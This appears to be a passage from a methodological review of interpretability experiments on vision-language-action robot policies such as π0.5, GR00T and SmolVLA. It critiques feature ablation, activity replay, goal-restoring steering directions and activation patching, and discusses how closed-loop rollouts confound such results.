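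In a set of ten tasks, the best feature for each of three concepts separated the tasks that involve the concept from the others with 100% accuracy. But with so few tasks, a search through thousands of features could find such detectors by chance. Suppose each feature had a fixed level for each task, and these levels ranked the tasks in random order. One feature in 10 would rank the only "interact" task first, one in 45 would rank the two "open" tasks first, and one in 120 would rank the seven "put" tasks first. An autoencoder for this part of the model has at least 4,096 features, so about 410, 91 and 34 of them would be perfect detectors by chance. A feature might also respond to the table or kitchen where a task takes place, rather than to the concept.

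Grant and colleagues then ablated single features in 15,096 combinations of concept and task. The share of combinations in which the success rate did not change varied widely between models:

| Model | Ablations with no effect |
|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 92% |
| X-VLA | 82% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 59% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 54% |
| SmolVLA | 28% |

Grant and colleagues take the harmless ablations as a sign that several features carry each concept, but the models may not use some of these features at all. The harmful ablations are also hard to interpret, because there are so many of them. In most layers of the movement-generating parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T, at least 40% of the ablations cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more. When so many features are each this important, a failure reveals little about what any one of them encodes. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that some of their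 "concept" features turned out to encode general elements of movement. As in iSEE, removing units for a concept sometimes improved performance. In the part of SmolVLA that processes images and language, ablating concept features lowered success by 10.7 percentage points on one group of tasks and raised it by 6.4 on another.

They also tested the directions that linear probes use. Their probes predicted the robot's actions with an $R^2$ of 97% to 98%. Removing the probes' directions from the activity reduced the $R^2$ to about zero, as it must by construction, and the robot then failed its tasks. They report no failure rate and no comparison with other directions of similar variance. A direction that predicts the movement this well is close to being the movement command, so it is unsurprising that the robot fails without it.

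In another experiment, Grant and colleagues identified the 20 hidden units, out of 1,024 in one late layer of $\pi_{0.5}$, that contributed most to telling four goals apart. While the robot worked on one task, they replaced these units' values with those from another task. In three of five pairs of tasks, the robot still completed the original task every time. They see this as evidence that the layer keeps the goal separate from the execution of the movement. But swapping 15 units associated with movement was equally harmless. Perhaps 20 or 15 units are too few to make a difference in this layer, in which case the experiment cannot be used to distinguish the two groups.

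### Replaying the activity of another task

In their most striking experiments, Grant and colleagues replaced much more of the activity. They recorded a model's activity during task A, then fed it into the same model at every step while the model received images of the scene for task B. They compared the robot's movements with those of an ordinary run of each task. With $\pi_{0.5}$, the movements were closer to those of task A in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and the robot completed task B in only 2.6%.

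| Model | Closer to task A, near-ties excluded | Closer to task A, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The second column for X-VLA and GR00T uses the velocity of the robot's hand instead of its commanded actions, which explains part of the difference. For GR00T, the replayed activity usually prevails under one measure and hardly ever does under the other.

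A score near 50% is also ambiguous. When Grant and colleagues replaced the activity of $\pi_{0.5}$ with random vectors of the same size, the movements were closer to task A in 45.5% of 200 episodes. Aimless movement resembles neither task, so chance decides which one it is closer to. SmolVLA's 52.1% combines two very different results, 78.6% from replaying activity in the part that generates movements and 25.6% from replaying it in the part that processes images and language.

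They repeated the experiment on a real robot arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$. Replayed activity made the arm carry out the recorded task in all 26 runs for one pair of tasks and in 18 of 26 for the reverse. The arm did so in none of the 49 runs without replay and in one of the 48 runs with random directions. The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 runs, the arm reached for the old position and closed on air if nothing was there. They conclude that the model holds movement programs tied to fixed coordinates in the workspace.

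This conclusion goes further than the replay experiments justify. The researchers replaced the activity in the last two of the 18 layers that generate movements with recorded activity at every step. They report that if the model also starts each movement from the same random noise, the output is exactly the recorded action. Replay at this point is therefore close to playing back a recording of the movement, which cannot respond to an object that has moved. Without replay, the same policy did reach for the displaced object. The experiment shows what these layers pass on to the arm, but not that the intact policy ignores where things are. The policy's failures without replay are better evidence of that. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which displacing objects reduced the success rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from between 92% and 98% to between 8% and 38%.

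Mixing activity from task A with activity from the current run is more informative than complete replay, because the current scene can still influence the movement. When a quarter of the activity came from task A, 4 of 35 episodes followed task A. When half did, 34 of 35 episodes followed it. Success on task B had already fallen from 34 to 19 of 35 episodes with the one-quarter mix. Measuring only success would have revealed this damage, but not that the robot had not switched to task A in most episodes.

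### Restoring a goal without its instruction

A less prominent experiment in the same study better illustrates a prediction derived from a concept. Grant and colleagues used scenes where the robot could pursue several goals, and replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length. They then edited the part of the model that processes images and language by adding the average difference between its activity under the true instruction and its activity under the filler. If this difference encodes the goal, the robot should carry out that goal and no other.

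For $\pi_{0.5}$, they added a single direction at one early layer:

| Condition | Completions of the chosen task |
|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 of 150 |
| Filler words, no edit | 12 of 150 |
| Filler words and the direction for the chosen task | 113 of 150 |
| Filler words and a random direction of the same size | 6 of 150 |
| Filler words and the edit for another task | 2 of 150 |

The last row shows the control that the Sokoban experiment lacked, an edit of the same kind with the wrong meaning. This edit did not help, so the content of the direction must matter. As in Sokoban, a damaged policy could not have produced the main result, because the robot had to complete a particular task.

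The effect depended on the architecture. In SmolVLA, a single direction never worked, but restoring the full activity at the instruction's positions worked in 44 of 50 episodes. OpenVLA-OFT completed the chosen task in 8 of 30 episodes with its edit and in 6 of 30 with a random direction. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the researchers searched for suitable layers and found two that worked after two others had failed. The direction came from runs of the same task in the same scene, so it may encode that task in that scene rather than a goal, such as "open the drawer", that would carry over to another kitchen.

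### When activity and behaviour disagree

Some researchers measure how much a change in the input alters a model's internal activity, and take a large effect as a sign that the model is sensitive to that change. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) found in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* that this inference can be misleading. They took 10,000 steps from recorded LIBERO demonstrations and altered the instructions, for example by replacing a word with a synonym, swapping "left" and "right", or deleting the instruction.

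They measured the causal effect of each layer by activation patching. They ran the model on the altered instruction, replaced one layer's activity with its activity under the original instruction, and recorded how the model's error relative to the demonstrated movement changed. To cover all layers with less computation, they estimated these effects from gradients and checked some of the estimates by actual patching. They also compared the two sets of activity using centred kernel alignment, which indicates whether inputs that produced similar activity under the original instructions still do so under the altered ones.

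In GR00T N1.7, swapping directions had some of the largest causal effects but hardly changed the similarity score. Deleting the instruction changed the score most. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that words such as "left" and "right" are close together in the model's internal space, so a small shift between them can have a large effect on the movement. The way the score is calculated may also contribute to this mismatch, since it first subtracts each unit's average. If every example's activity shifted by the same amount, the score would not change, even if the robot moved the opposite way.

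The study also tests how the model uses nouns. If the noun in the instruction determines which object the robot handles, replacing it with a synonym should have little effect, and replacing it with the name of an object absent from the scene should have a large one. In GR00T N1.7, the two estimated effects were almost the same. This counts against the idea that the part of the model that generates movements relies on the noun to pick out the object, at least in scenes where the images make the task fairly clear.

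Gradients were a good substitute for patching in GR00T, where the estimated effects had a correlation of 0.946 with those measured by patching. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the correlation was 0.089, and for swapped directions the gradient estimate was positive while the measured effect was negative. Conclusions about $\pi_{0.5}$ are therefore more reliable when they are based on actual patching.

Wulff and Cangelosi compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so a model that correctly moved right when the instruction was changed to "right" would have a larger error than one that did not respond to the change. Their results can show that wording influences the movement, but not whether the model follows the instruction. To test whether it does, the robot has to act on its own predictions.

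### What rollouts add and what they confuse

Only a closed-loop rollout, in which the agent's actions determine what it perceives next, can show whether an ablation matters for the task. An ablated agent may make slightly worse choices at many steps and still reach its target, or it may fail because of a single changed choice.

Small effects can also build up. Suppose an intact agent takes a wrong turn at 1% of steps and an ablated one at 3%. Over 50 steps, the chance of making no wrong turn falls from 61% to 22%. If a single wrong turn causes failure, a change of two percentage points per decision lowers the success rate by 39 points. A large drop in success can therefore come from ablating a unit that has only a small effect on each decision.

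After the first wrong turn, the ablated agent sees different things from the intact one. It may enter a narrow corridor and start bumping into walls, although the ablated unit has nothing to do with collisions. Counting collisions over the whole episode would then suggest that the unit encodes obstacles, even though the intact agent might have bumped into just as many walls in the same corridor.

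Results from Grant and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. They ablated features of GR00T N1.5 either throughout an episode or only in its early, middle or late part. The average success rates, with a baseline of 100%, were:

| Period of ablation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole episode | 69.5% |
| Early part | 70.3% |
| Middle part | 86.2% |
| Late part | 86.4% |

Ablating these features only early in the episode reduced the success rate almost as much as ablating them throughout. The model may use them mainly at the start, perhaps to choose what to reach for. Or it may use them throughout, but early errors leave the arm in a position from which it cannot recover. Success rates alone are not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

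Forced paths remove this confusion and show which action scores change first and in which situations, but they can't show whether the agent would have corrected itself. Researchers could first check the predicted change on forced paths, then use rollouts to find out whether it matters. They could start both agents' rollouts from the same state with the same random numbers and compare them up to the first step at which their actions differ. Both agents have seen the same images until then, so different images can't have caused the first difference, though they could have caused almost any later one.

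Researchers can also use a simulator to trace how an early error persists. Suppose they ablate unit 10 for only the first 20 steps of an ObjectNav episode. Any later effect must come from the agent's position or its memory. To find out which, they can move the agent to where the intact agent would be at that step, while keeping its memory. If the effect disappears, it came from the agent's position. If it remains, the ablation left a lasting change in the agent's memory.
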